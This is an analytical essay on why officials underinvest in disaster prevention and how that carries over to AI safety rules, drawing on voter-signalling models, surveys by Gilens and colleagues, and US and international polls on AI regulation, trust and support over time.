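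Companies may also pay lobbyists to stop safety rules, in which case a self-serving legislator would oppose them. A legislator who supported a rule despite this pressure would look public-spirited, as in the example with the two spending rates swapped. Two voters who agree about the danger from AI might therefore draw opposite conclusions about the motives of a bill's supporters, if one believes that the industry wrote the bill and the other that the industry fought it. The models cannot show which belief is more common or more accurate.

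People can dispute costs in the same way. In Andrews's experiment, leaders profited by exaggerating the cost of prevention, and an agency that wanted a larger budget might do the same. A company that wanted to defeat a rule would also have reason to exaggerate the cost, but to discourage people from paying it. Cost conflation could make such claims easier to believe, because people who hear that AI might cause a catastrophe may assume that any useful protection must be ruinously expensive, although some tests are cheap. Andrews and Ryan did not study AI, so this is only a plausible extension of their result.

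### What independent verification could do

One reply is that an independent body could assess the measures for voters and publish its findings, much as a building inspector does for house buyers. For AI, inspectors could plant flaws in a model to see whether a required test catches them, and check how much the test costs.

Some experimental evidence supports this reply. *Natural Disasters and the Intangibility of Risk Reduction* reports a laboratory experiment in which participants paid to reduce the risk of a disaster. The researchers varied whether participants could find out what had caused the outcome. Participants contributed more in later rounds when they could see that their efforts had succeeded. They cut their contributions after a loss when they could not tell what had caused the disaster.

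A reliable inspector could help voters tell useful prevention from waste. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 30% of proposed projects are worthwhile, that public-spirited politicians fund only those, and that self-serving politicians fund 80% of all projects regardless of merit. A voter initially thinks there is a 60% chance that the incumbent is public-spirited. If the incumbent funds a project and there is no report, that estimate falls to 36%. If the inspector reports that the project is worthwhile, the estimate rises to 65%. If the inspector reports that the project is wasteful, the estimate falls to zero.

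The more wasteful projects the inspector approves, the less voters can learn from an approval. If the inspector approves more than about 11% of wasteful projects, an approved project makes the incumbent look worse than before. An inspector who approves everything leaves the voter at 36% again. Voters who believe that the leading companies or the agency have captured the inspector will treat every approval as if the inspector approved everything, even if the inspector is honest.

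Inspecting only funded projects would also leave officials with a reason to do nothing. The voter would think an incumbent who spends nothing is 84% likely to be public-spirited, compared with 65% for one who funds a project that passes inspection. If the figure for the challenger were 70%, the incumbent who spent nothing would win, while the one who funded the project would lose. The inspector can correct this by also reporting worthwhile projects that the incumbent refused. In the example, only a self-serving politician refuses such a project, so reporting the refusal would lower the voter's estimate to zero. For AI, inspectors would have to assess the rules that legislators rejected as well as those they passed.

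### When verification would fail

Inspectors can make matters worse by checking whether a danger turned out to be real instead of whether the precaution made sense at the time. In *To Act or not to Act?*, Fishman and Klunover (2020) model a politician who must decide whether to pay for protection against a possible disaster. A competent politician knows the actual probability of the disaster, while an incompetent one knows only the average. If the politician acts, voters may later find out whether the disaster would otherwise have struck. For example, they cannot tell whether there was a flood if a floodgate blocks all the water, but they can if it lets a harmless amount through.

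Fishman and Klunover first assume that voters judge a politician only by whether the decision looks right afterward. If y is the probability that voters never learn whether the disaster would have happened once the politician provides protection, a competent politician provides it when the probability of disaster is above (1 − y) / (2 − y). The cost of protection equals the average probability of disaster times the damage the disaster would do, so voters are better off with protection whenever the actual probability is above average.

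Suppose a disaster has an average probability of 10%. If the truth always comes out (y = 0), the politician acts only when the probability is above 50%. She ignores a 30% danger, even though protection would be well worth its cost, because the precaution would probably prove unnecessary and she would lose the election. If the truth never comes out (y = 1), she acts on almost any danger. Her decisions match what voters would want only if the truth stays hidden about 89% of the time.

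Large precautions against an AI catastrophe could be justified even if the catastrophe was unlikely, so reviewers who asked only whether it would have happened would usually condemn the precautions. They would do better to judge the decision by the odds at the time, as voters mostly did in the experiment by Schwaninger and colleagues, but for AI they would first have to agree on the odds.

Fishman and Klunover reach a bleaker result for voters who also reject any incumbent whose choice suggests they are less competent than the challenger. An incompetent politician knows only the average danger and so always makes the same choice. If competent politicians sometimes chose differently, that choice would signal incompetence, and no politician would want to make it. The only equilibria are therefore that every politician always acts or that none ever does, and voters learn nothing from either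 choice. This holds even if voters sometimes discover the actual danger later. However, these voters judge competence only by the choice itself, not by how well it matched the danger later revealed. Voters who used that information might reward good judgement, so the result is a weak argument against verification.

Verification also depends on the state having staff who can do it. Slough, in *Bureaucratic Quality and Electoral Accountability*, models politicians who differ in how well they can supervise officials. When the bureaucracy is poor, neither competent nor incompetent politicians find it worthwhile to fund public goods. Both divert the money, so voters can't tell them apart. By analogy, an AI inspectorate without engineers who understand frontier models might not help voters distinguish a serious legislator from a careless one.

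Even accurate findings may not change votes if they only confirm what people already think. In a field experiment before Mexico's 2015 municipal elections, Larreguy, Marshall and colleagues (2022) told voters in randomly selected precincts about mayors' misuse of public money. According to a summary by EGAP, a research network on governance, the audit results did not reduce the incumbent's vote share where voters already considered the incumbent sufficiently corrupt. Similarly, if a report found that an AI safety rule mainly served the leading companies, its sponsor might lose few votes among people who had already assumed so. A favourable report would surprise these people more, but only if they believed the inspector.

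## The view that the public wants prevention and officials misjudge it

The political scientists Martin Gilens, Tali Mendelberg and Nicholas Short asked Americans directly how much prevention they want, which election returns and models of suspicious voters do not measure. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, they conclude that most people want more prevention and would reward politicians for it. They attribute the problem to institutions and suspect that officials underestimate public demand.

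### What Americans told the researchers

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 American adults in the summer and autumn of 2021, and another 2,104 in the autumn of 2023. They explained the difference between relief and prevention to respondents and reminded them that much higher spending might require a tax increase. When respondents to the 2021 survey had to choose a priority, 69% chose prevention, 20% chose relief and 11% gave another answer. When they were asked about each kind of spending separately, 29% wanted "much more" for prevention and 22% for relief.

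Distrust of government weakened this support without removing it. On a 100-point scale of support for prevention spending, people with high trust in the federal government scored about 11 points above people with low trust, after controls for age, race and gender. Democrats scored about 15 points above Republicans. Prevention still ranked ahead of relief for clear majorities of Republicans, Trump voters, people with little trust in government and people who saw little need for experts, but only about half of each group supported spending more.

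People sometimes invent an opinion when asked for one. To check for this, the researchers had respondents write down their thoughts about disaster spending before anyone mentioned prevention or relief. About 30% brought up prevention and 33% relief. Those who brought up prevention scored about 10 points higher on a later question about prevention spending, so at least some respondents seem to have already held the opinion.

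The first survey took place during the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have inflated the results. By 2023, cable news coverage of Covid had fallen from 209 minutes a month to 33, and the share of people who wanted more prevention spending had fallen from 68.2% to 61.6%. Only about 700 people in 2023 answered the question in its original wording, so the true fall in support could be anywhere from about 2 to 11 points. Even so, it was small compared with the fall in concern about flood protection in New Orleans in the years after Katrina. The New Orleans surveys measured how much the issue was on people's minds, while Gilens and colleagues measured which side people took, and people may keep favouring prevention long after they stop thinking about it.

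Both surveys used non-probability samples. A company recruited people who take surveys for pay, and the researchers weighted the answers to match the population by age, education, income and party. Weighting can't correct for traits that nobody measured, so if people who patiently fill in questionnaires are also more inclined to plan ahead, the surveys overstate support for prevention.

### Arguments for the other side

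In the 2021 survey, each respondent also rated nine reasons to put prevention first and ten reasons to put relief first, from 0 ("not a reason") to 1 ("a very good reason"). The prevention reasons averaged 0.64 and the relief reasons 0.47. One reason for relief was that people can hardly tell whether leaders are really preventing disasters, and that prevention money is easier to misspend because it is less visible. This reason, which is close to the argument that voters cannot tell useful prevention from waste, scored 0.52. Gilens and colleagues infer that such worries do little to limit support for prevention, although the score was above the average for relief reasons. Someone who distrusts officials may also distrust them with relief money, and would then not see waste as a reason to choose relief.

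The researchers used these lists to test how firmly people held their views. Half of the respondents read the reasons for prevention, said whether they agreed with prioritizing it, and then did the same for relief. The other half started with relief. The researchers could therefore compare people who had read only one side's arguments with people who had read both. In the results, 0 means strong disagreement, 0.5 is neutral and 1 means strong agreement:

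| Proposal | After arguments for it only | After arguments for both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritize prevention over relief | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Prioritize relief over prevention | 0.61 | 0.55 |

Opposing arguments reduced support for each proposal by about the same amount, and prevention remained much more popular than relief. However, all four averages are above 0.5, and nobody can consistently put prevention before relief and relief before prevention. Some respondents must have agreed with whichever proposal they had just read arguments for. People who read both lists also read the supporting arguments last, which favoured each proposal. The test therefore doesn't show how well support holds up when people read the opposing arguments last.

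### A governor who raises taxes for prevention

To connect these preferences to voting, the researchers described a governor who was seeking re-election after one term. A random half of respondents had to imagine that they had voted for the governor last time, and the other half that they had not. Each respondent then judged four versions of the governor. Those who spent more had also raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for it, while those who did not had avoided both. Answers ran from 0 (definitely would not vote for the governor) to 1 (definitely would):

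| What the governor did | Average likelihood of a vote |
|---|---|
| Raised prevention spending | 0.57 |
| Did not raise prevention spending | 0.44 |
| Raised relief spending | 0.48 |
| Did not raise relief spending | 0.45 |

Gilens and colleagues estimated the gains with this equation:

likelihood of a vote = a + b₁ × voted before + b₂ × prevention + b₃ × raised spending + b₄ × (prevention × raised spending)

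Each variable is 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't. The gain from raising relief spending is b₃, or 0.039. The gain from raising prevention spending is b₃ + b₄, or 0.039 + 0.090 = 0.129, which is 3.3 times as large. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points with more prevention spending and by 1.5 with more relief spending.

The other coefficient, b₁, is a reason not to take these sizes literally. The researchers meant the imagined past vote to stand in for party loyalty and everything else that draws a voter to a candidate, but it changed the answer by only 0.041. In a real election, party loyalty would count for far more. Respondents knew almost nothing else about the governor, so they gave the spending decision a lot of weight. They had also just read, among the reasons for prevention, that by some estimates each dollar spent on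 it saves $15. The experiment is better evidence of which policy well-informed voters would prefer than of how many votes that policy would win.

### Prevention on the ballot

Ballot measures avoid some of these problems because the voters and the money are real. The researchers searched a national database for state measures on natural disaster prevention between 1990 and 2022 and found twelve. Legislatures had placed eleven of them on general election ballots as referendums. Voters approved nine of these eleven (82%), compared with 75% of all referendums that legislatures placed on general election ballots between 1990 and 2016.

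With only eleven measures, the higher rate is weak evidence. Nine passed, compared with about eight at the usual rate, and the 95% confidence interval for the pass rate runs from 48% to 98%. Three of the measures are also only loosely related to prevention. Missouri's created a reserve for emergencies that included revenue shortfalls, one of Louisiana's let the state use a reserve fund for the costs of declared disasters, and a failed California measure would have paid for both relief and prevention after an earthquake. Seven of the other eight passed, so the high pass rate does not depend on these three.

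The referendums show that voters will often approve large sums for a specific proposal. Texans backed about $800 million for flood projects with 78% of the vote, and New Jersey voters approved $400 million for dams and flood control. But many of the measures relied on bonds or existing reserves, which hide or postpone the cost to taxpayers. The twelfth measure, a 2022 California proposal to tax incomes above $2 million to fund electric vehicles and wildfire prevention, won only 43%. Legislators also choose what to put on the ballot and when, and they presumably avoid proposals they expect to lose.

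Gilens and colleagues found only one state-wide poll that they could compare with a result, on California's 2006 flood bonds. About two weeks before the vote, 59.6% of likely voters with an opinion supported the measure, and it then won 64.3%. The match is reassuring, but the poll was about a specific measure shortly before a vote, a year after Hurricane Katrina. It can't show that answers about prevention in general, or about imaginary governors, predict behaviour equally well.

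### Choosing between prevention and cure, or judging one alone

Experiments on health spending give a more specific reason for doubt. In *Prevention praised, cure preferred* (Meertens, Van de Gaar and colleagues, 2013), some Dutch participants read that a fictional professor had developed a course to help smokers quit, and others read that he had developed an operation for lung cancer. The course cost €375 per person and saved one smoker in 40, while the operation cost €3,750 and saved one patient in four, so each cost €15,000 per life saved.

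In the first experiment, with 82 train passengers, those who read about the operation wanted health insurance to cover 63% of its cost, compared with 47% among those who read about the course. The second experiment, with 122 people online, replaced the course with a pill, and the figures were 78% for the operation and 56% for the pill. Participants who judged one option alone valued the operation more partly because they saw it as more urgent. When the researchers then mentioned the alternative and asked which should get more money, participants in both experiments leaned towards prevention.

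These were small, well-educated groups, and some participants may have thought that smokers should pay for their own courses. Other measures, such as how much people would donate, showed no clear difference. But an earlier experiment by Corso and colleagues on food-borne illness, which Meertens and colleagues summarize, produced the same reversal. People who considered a single programme were willing to pay far more for treatment than for prevention, though both reduced the risk of death equally. When they had to choose between the two, more than 70% chose prevention.

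That figure is close to the 69% who put disaster prevention ahead of relief, in a question that also made people choose. Gilens and colleagues had defined prevention and relief side by side before asking that question. In written answers given before those definitions, slightly more people mentioned relief than prevention. People's preference for prevention may therefore depend partly on being able to compare the two, which they seldom can outside a survey. When a governor hands out cheques after a flood, for example, voters see the cheques, but nobody mentions the levee that the same money could have built.

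Respondents judged four governors in a row and might have adjusted later answers to fit earlier ones, so the researchers repeated the analysis with only the first governor each respondent saw. A governor who had raised prevention spending scored 0.092 higher than one who had raised relief spending, about the same as the difference across all the answers. If people always favoured relief when judging one official at a time, the governor who had raised relief spending should have scored higher.

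This weakens the objection but doesn't fully answer it, because respondents had already chosen between prevention and relief, and rated nineteen reasons for one or the other, before they saw the first governor. A stricter test would open the survey with a single governor and tell each respondent about only one kind of spending.

The view that officials misjudge the public requires only that people want much more prevention than they get, which might be true even if their preference for prevention over relief proved fragile. The strongest evidence for this is that most respondents wanted to spend more on prevention after being reminded about taxes, though that question also followed the side-by-side definitions of prevention and relief.

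### What legislators believe about voters

Evidence that officials misjudge this demand is thinner and comes mainly from *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, 2022), which surveyed the American public and state legislators. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, and both groups were open to spending more on preparedness. But legislators reported being less responsive to attentive voters' preferences on preparedness than on relief. The 2035 Initiative's policy brief on the study, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, adds that legislators typically think the public cares more about relief.

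According to Gilens and colleagues, respondents in the same study learned what their state spent on disasters and how much damage it had suffered. On average, they wanted about six times the current spending, for preparedness and relief alike. Bechtel and Mannino's median respondent divided $100 million almost evenly between the two, giving 48% to preparedness. These results support the claim that people want more prevention, but they give weaker support to the claim that people prefer it to relief.

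Correcting legislators' beliefs about public opinion would not necessarily change how they act, because they may already be right about what wins votes. Suppose that voters want prevention and relief equally but notice only relief. A legislator who thinks they prefer relief would be wrong about their preferences but could still correctly expect relief to win more votes. Healy and Malhotra's election results, in which relief won votes and preparedness did not, suggest that such legislators may understand their own interests quite well.

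There is some evidence that officials might support prevention more if they believed voters wanted it. Gilens and colleagues cite research by Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas on local officials in Canada, who were more likely to support long-term investments if they believed that voters look beyond the short term. This is only a correlation, and officials who favour such investments for other reasons may find it easy to believe that voters agree. In an experiment, Mullin and Hansen found that telling local officials that a newspaper had covered an infrastructure failure that caused flooding made them more willing to support repairs that required a large tax increase. But these officials were responding to the salience that publicity gave the issue, not to information about what voters wanted.

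Officials may also understand public opinion and ignore it. A reader of *Experts and the politics of disaster prevention*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, noted that US policy on guns and health insurance has long differed from what people tell pollsters they want. The usual explanation is that groups who would lose from a change are better organized than the public that would gain. For instance, developers who want to build on a floodplain attend the planning meeting, but most of the people who would later be flooded do not. In the same post, Mendelberg leaves open whether prevention experts have less influence because politicians underestimate public support.

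### How strong support can leave no trace in elections

The surveys and the election returns contradict each other only if voters know what their officials spend on prevention. Gilens and colleagues think voters mostly don't know, because journalists cover disasters and the relief that follows, and officials who expect no reward have little reason to publicize prevention. Respondents in the governor experiment did not lack this information, because they were all told what the governor had done.

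The electoral effect of a policy is roughly the share of voters who know about it multiplied by how strongly those voters respond. In Healy and Malhotra's data, preparedness had at most about 15% of the effect of relief. If voters who know about both reward them equally, low awareness could explain this difference as long as fewer than about 15 voters know about preparedness for every 100 who know about relief. If they reward prevention 3.3 times as strongly as relief, as in the governor experiment, the limit is about 5 in 100.

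Such ignorance is plausible for federal programmes this small. The calculation applies a finding about a hypothetical governor to presidential elections, so it shows only that the surveys and the election results can both be accurate. The president's party gained votes in the Project Impact communities, which fits this explanation.

Other election results fit this view less well. Collective relief, such as clearing debris, won no votes, although residents almost certainly saw the work. Perhaps they didn't know that the federal government was paying for it. But if voters reward direct payments and not public works, publicizing prevention would achieve little.

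Arceneaux and Stein (2006) studied a large American city that flooded shortly before a mayoral election. Most residents had an opinion on whether government policies had left their neighbourhood better or worse prepared, and those who thought it was worse prepared were more likely to oppose the mayor. This suggests that voters can take preparedness into account after a disaster has drawn attention to it. But residents who already disliked the mayor may have judged the preparations more harshly.

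In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party*, Short says that officials should feel "emboldened" by the survey findings to invest in prevention, and that a backlash is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful, has bipartisan support and is clearly explained. The surveys did not vary any of these conditions. The first condition also depends on voters being able to recognize waste, which they cannot do in Gailmard and Patty's model.

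### What carries over to AI

If the same pattern holds for AI, legislators who vote for pre-release testing could gain support by telling people about it, and those who vote against it may be underestimating how popular it is. Researchers could check this by asking voters what they want and legislators what they think voters want, as Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor did for disasters.

Support for disaster prevention may not transfer so easily to AI safety measures, because everyone agrees that floods and epidemics happen. Respondents to the survey by Gilens and colleagues gave the lowest rating of all nineteen reasons, 0.28, to the claim that severe disasters are unlikely to happen again soon. Opponents of an AI safety measure can similarly claim that an AI catastrophe is unlikely to happen soon, and there has been no past AI catastrophe to cite against them. Mendelberg also points out that disaster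 prevention, unlike climate policy, is not very polarized. AI proposals could lose that advantage if the parties took opposite sides.

Legislators also rarely compare an AI safety measure with the cost of cleaning up after an accident. They are more likely to debate it alone, or against the benefits of faster development. In the Dutch train experiment, people favoured prevention more strongly if they had just read about the operation, and Meertens and colleagues suggest that describing the cost and difficulty of a cure could raise support for prevention. For AI, a campaigner could compare the price of testing a model with the price of restoring hospital computers after a cyberattack. Campaigners would find this comparison harder to make for a catastrophe that left nothing to restore, even though preventing one would matter most.

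## Public support for AI safety measures when costs are named, and over time

Pollsters who test support for AI safety measures usually set them against innovation, speed or the race with China. They don't offer a choice between prevention and relief, as surveys about floods can, because no AI catastrophe has yet required relief. The answers show how people weigh safety against what they might lose. They show less about whether people would answer the same way after ten years without a catastrophe, because few pollsters have asked the same question about AI more than once or twice.

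### Safety against innovation in seven countries

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three about AI at work, three about policing and three about war. Before each set of three, they read a short account of the benefits and risks. Every proposal had three features, which varied at random:

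- its purpose, which was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI"
- its makers, either government authorities or technology firms
- its reach, either national or international

People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. They also favoured government over firms and international over national rules, but these gaps were only about a quarter as large.

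The 12-point gap understates how often respondents chose safety over innovation when a pair offered both. The three features allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 proposals, and the survey never paired a proposal with an identical one. Of the seven possible partners for any proposal, three have the same purpose, so those pairs don't measure the preference between safety and innovation. In the other four-sevenths of pairs, the gap must have been about 0.12 / (4/7) = 0.21. Respondents therefore chose the safety proposal in about 60% of these pairs and the innovation proposal in about 40%.

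Ordinary polls tend to find much bigger majorities for safety than the experiment did. One likely reason is that both options in the experiment were regulations, so people who picked innovation were still picking rules. Even the less popular features averaged above the midpoint on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Respondents also had two other features to consider, while a single poll question focuses everyone's attention on safety.

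The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. Respondents in China also leaned toward safety, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may care more about growth from technology. An Ipsos survey of 32 countries, summarized by the Social Science Research Council, found a similar divide. People in Asia and Latin America were more likely to expect more benefits than drawbacks from AI, while people in Europe and North America were more likely to be nervous about it.

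Highly educated respondents with high incomes and managerial or professional jobs leaned less towards safety than other respondents. Many legislators fit that description. If they judge the public by the people they know, they may underestimate public demand for safety. Lundgren and Tallberg did not survey legislators, so they could not test this.

The preference for safety over innovation was about equally strong for AI in work, policing and war, which is some reason to expect it in other settings. But these three are an imperfect guide to support for measures against a catastrophe from frontier models, because they involve harms that researchers can count, such as lost jobs and wrongful arrests. The proposals also did not specify how much innovation people would lose or how much safety they would get in return.

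### What the questions ask people to give up

American polls vary widely in whether and how they present the costs of AI safety measures. A 2025 Gallup survey named slower development as the cost (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters in May 2026 whether regulation should put the public interest or innovation first. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for a cautious approach to AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) and included counterarguments with its questions. Other pollsters named no cost. Quinnipiac University's March poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covers feelings about AI. AP-NORC, a research centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, polled 2,140 adults in September (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing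 too fast*).

| Poll | What people judged | Cost in the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 (Vigers and Lall) | Rules for AI safety and data security, or the fastest possible development | Slower development | 80% rules, 9% speed |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Protecting the public interest, or promoting innovation | Lower priority for innovation | 80% public interest, 19% innovation |
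| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory standards, or no regulation | A counterargument | 78% standards, 8% none |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | Concern and excitement about AI | None | More concern than excitement |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 (Labow) | The pace of AI development | None | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |

Gallup's question is the clearest test of the first three because it told people what would happen if they chose the rules. But its wording favored the rules in two ways. The word "maintain" suggests that the rules already exist and that dropping them would be the risky change. The question also combined safety with data security, which many people worry about whether or not they fear a catastrophe. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that 71% of American adults expect AI to make their personal information less secure. Some of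 the 80% may therefore have been thinking about data security rather than catastrophe.

None of the questions named a sum of money, a price rise or a product that people would have to do without, or reminded respondents about taxes as Gilens and colleagues did. But ordinary people would lose very little under many AI safety measures, as David Byler of the polling firm Noble Predictive Insights argued in Mountain Media News' *Most Americans want government to regulate artificial intelligence* (2025). He said that a person with a normal job loses nothing when the government regulates AI, so anyone who is at all worried sees only benefits, though AI's enthusiasts would disagree. If he is right, high support in polls partly reflects how little people think they would have to give up.

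People who use AI a lot have more to lose from slower or more restricted products, so their answers give a rough idea of how having something to lose affects support. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) breaks down its results by how often people had used AI in the past month. In the summer of 2026, 63% of heavy users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 70% of light users and 71% of people who had not used it. Only 6% of heavy users thought the government had done too much. Having something to lose seems to reduce support a little, but heavy users also differ from other people in age and outlook, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.

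The AI Policy Institute's poll compared measures of differing severity, though its choice of questions calls for some caution. Respondents preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and a temporary ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. A ban would cost far more than standards, yet the share who preferred no regulation was only nine points higher when the alternative was a ban. When people could choose between standards and a ban on more powerful systems, 66% chose standards and 21% chose the ban. Most people therefore seem to prefer standards, but would accept a ban if the alternative was to do nothing.

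A survey by the University of Maryland (2025) presented the opposing case more fairly by asking respondents to consider the argument that regulation may harm innovation. Many found the argument persuasive, but majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals for regulating AI that were before Congress. The questionnaire, by the university's Program for Public Consultation (2025), also told respondents that people had used AI to spread misinformation, make fake videos and steal private data. These harms are much easier to observe than a catastrophe that a safety test prevents, and they may explain some of the support.

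Believing that AI is moving too fast is also different from wanting the government to act. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 70% of adults under 30 in the AP-NORC poll thought development was too fast, compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over. Fox News found the opposite age pattern on regulation. Among voters under 30, 69% considered it urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, compared with 84% of those aged 65 and over. Similarly, 66% of the younger group put the public interest before innovation, compared with 88% of the older group. An official who treated complaints about the pace of AI as support for safety rules would overestimate that support among the young and underestimate it among the old.

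### Slowing down while staying ahead of China

Opponents of AI safety rules often argue that the rules would make the United States fall behind China. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 85% of Americans agreed that countries were already competing for the most advanced AI, and 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. In the same sample, 80% wanted to keep safety rules even if AI development slowed, so at least 59% wanted the rules and also thought a US lead important. These people may believe that the country can slow down a little and still lead. Or they may want two incompatible things and not have had to choose between them, since Gallup's question about rules did not mention other countries.

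About eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same of promoting innovation and slightly fewer of competing with China, the Associated Press reported. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to stress competition. People rated each goal separately, so the poll shows which goals they considered more important, but not whether they would give up one for another.

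Pollsters who make people choose between caution and beating China tend to word the options to favour their own side. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute offered a choice between a careful, controlled approach and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred caution. But the question described caution as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so even a voter who cared only about national security could choose it. On another question in the poll, 50% wanted the United States to use its lead to enforce safety restrictions and tests that would stop any country from building a very powerful system, while 23% wanted to build one as fast as possible to outpace China.

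America's New Majority Project, a partisan polling project, asked about the opposite danger. A plurality of respondents agreed that the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid development at home. The project concluded that the threat from China can soften support for restrictions, but still only a minority favored rapid development. The two groups wanted different results and worded their questions accordingly, yet both found that most people did not want to rush. The number who would accept a given restriction evidently depends on the wording, which message experiments test more systematically.

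Support for acting jointly with other countries is much weaker than support for rules in general, even though an international rule could remove the fear that a rival will exploit a pause. Fox News found that 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49% wanted it to act independently. About six in ten Democrats favoured coordination and about six in ten Republicans opposed it. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people in five countries preferred international rules. But in the two countries whose agreement would matter most, Americans had no clear preference and the Chinese preferred national rules.

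### Trust in those who would write and follow the rules

People may want a rule and still doubt that anyone will write a good one or obey it. Gottfried and colleagues, who work at the Pew Research Center, asked about both in February 2026, with questions that Pew had also used in 2024. They counted independents with the party they lean towards:

| Not too much or no confidence in | All, 2024 | All, 2026 | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
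|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 67% | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 59% | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

The figures for all adults barely changed, but distrust of government regulation rose by 20 points among Democrats and fell by 9 among Republicans. The obvious explanation is that the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys. If so, many respondents were judging the president's party rather than the government's ability to check an AI model, and their answers would shift back if the presidency changed parties again.

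Pew's question also does not show why people doubt the government's ability to regulate AI. In the Annenberg survey, 68% of adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. If that figure and Pew's 67% describe the same public, then at least 35% of adults both want more regulation and doubt that the government can regulate well. Some of them might suspect officials of waste or favouritism, as the voters do in Gailmard and Patty's model, and might give them no credit for a new rule. Others might lack confidence because the government has done so little, and might well reward officials for a new rule.

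In the surveys by Gilens and colleagues, people who distrusted the government were less supportive of spending to prevent disasters, but Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in government and support for regulating AI. Perhaps people who distrust officials object more to giving them money than to giving them powers over technology companies. The studies also measured support differently and covered different countries, which could explain the different results.

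Trust in companies is low too. In 2026, 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% thought technology companies had not done enough to prevent harm to society. Yet 54% of the voters in the Fox News poll thought the technology industry should have a great deal of responsibility for AI regulation, slightly more than the 51% who thought the federal government should. Respondents may have meant that the industry should fix the problems it causes, which they could believe without trusting it.

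When Gallup asked who should test AI systems for safety before their release, 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the companies themselves. Testing by independent experts would help voters tell useful measures from wasteful ones, provided voters continued to see the experts as independent. Neither party has much of an advantage on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither.

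Confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI varies much more between countries than within the United States. A KPMG survey of 17 countries, summarized in Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), found that 71% of people thought AI regulation necessary. Confidence was 86% in China and 70% in India, but 49% in the United States and 45% in the United Kingdom. In several countries, support for regulation is evidently distinct from trust in regulators.

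### Questions asked more than once

A change in the wording of a question can easily shift the result by more than a year of events does. The following table therefore includes only questions that the same organization repeated in the same series. Besides Gottfried and colleagues, Gallup and the Annenberg centre, it draws on the Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026):

| Answer | Source | Earlier results | Latest result |
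|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew Research Center | 38% (December 2022), 52% (summer 2023), 51% (August 2024), 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
| AI does more harm than good | Gallup | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | Pew Research Center | 64% (August 2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | Gottfried and colleagues | 62% (2024) | 67% (February 2026) |
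| AI's effect on the US over ten years will be negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 42% (February–March 2026) | 39% (June–July 2026) |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 65% (February–March 2026) | 68% (June–July 2026) |
| Opposed to new data centres nearby | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |

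Pew's series on concern is the longest. The table omits its 2021 survey because Pew described AI differently then. Between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points. It then stayed between 50% and 52% for three years.

In Gallup's polls, the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025 and then rose by eight. Pew's figure hardly moved over those years, so whether concern faded depends on the question. Gallup asks people to judge AI's effects, and experience with useful products might soften that judgement without making anyone less uneasy. The later rise was steepest among adults under 30, of whom 27% saw more harm than good in 2024 and 47% in 2026.

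Only one question in the table, on whether the government has done too little, comes close to measuring support for AI safety measures. The rise from 65% to 68% was not statistically significant (the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 7). The Annenberg centre interviewed 1,241 of the same people both times, which gives a somewhat more precise estimate, but their average rise of 3.4 points was still just small enough to be explained by chance. The question also mentions no cost. Gallup's question about slower development would be better for tracking support over time, but *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), Gallup's summary of its follow-up survey of 3,152 adults, gives no newer figure for it.

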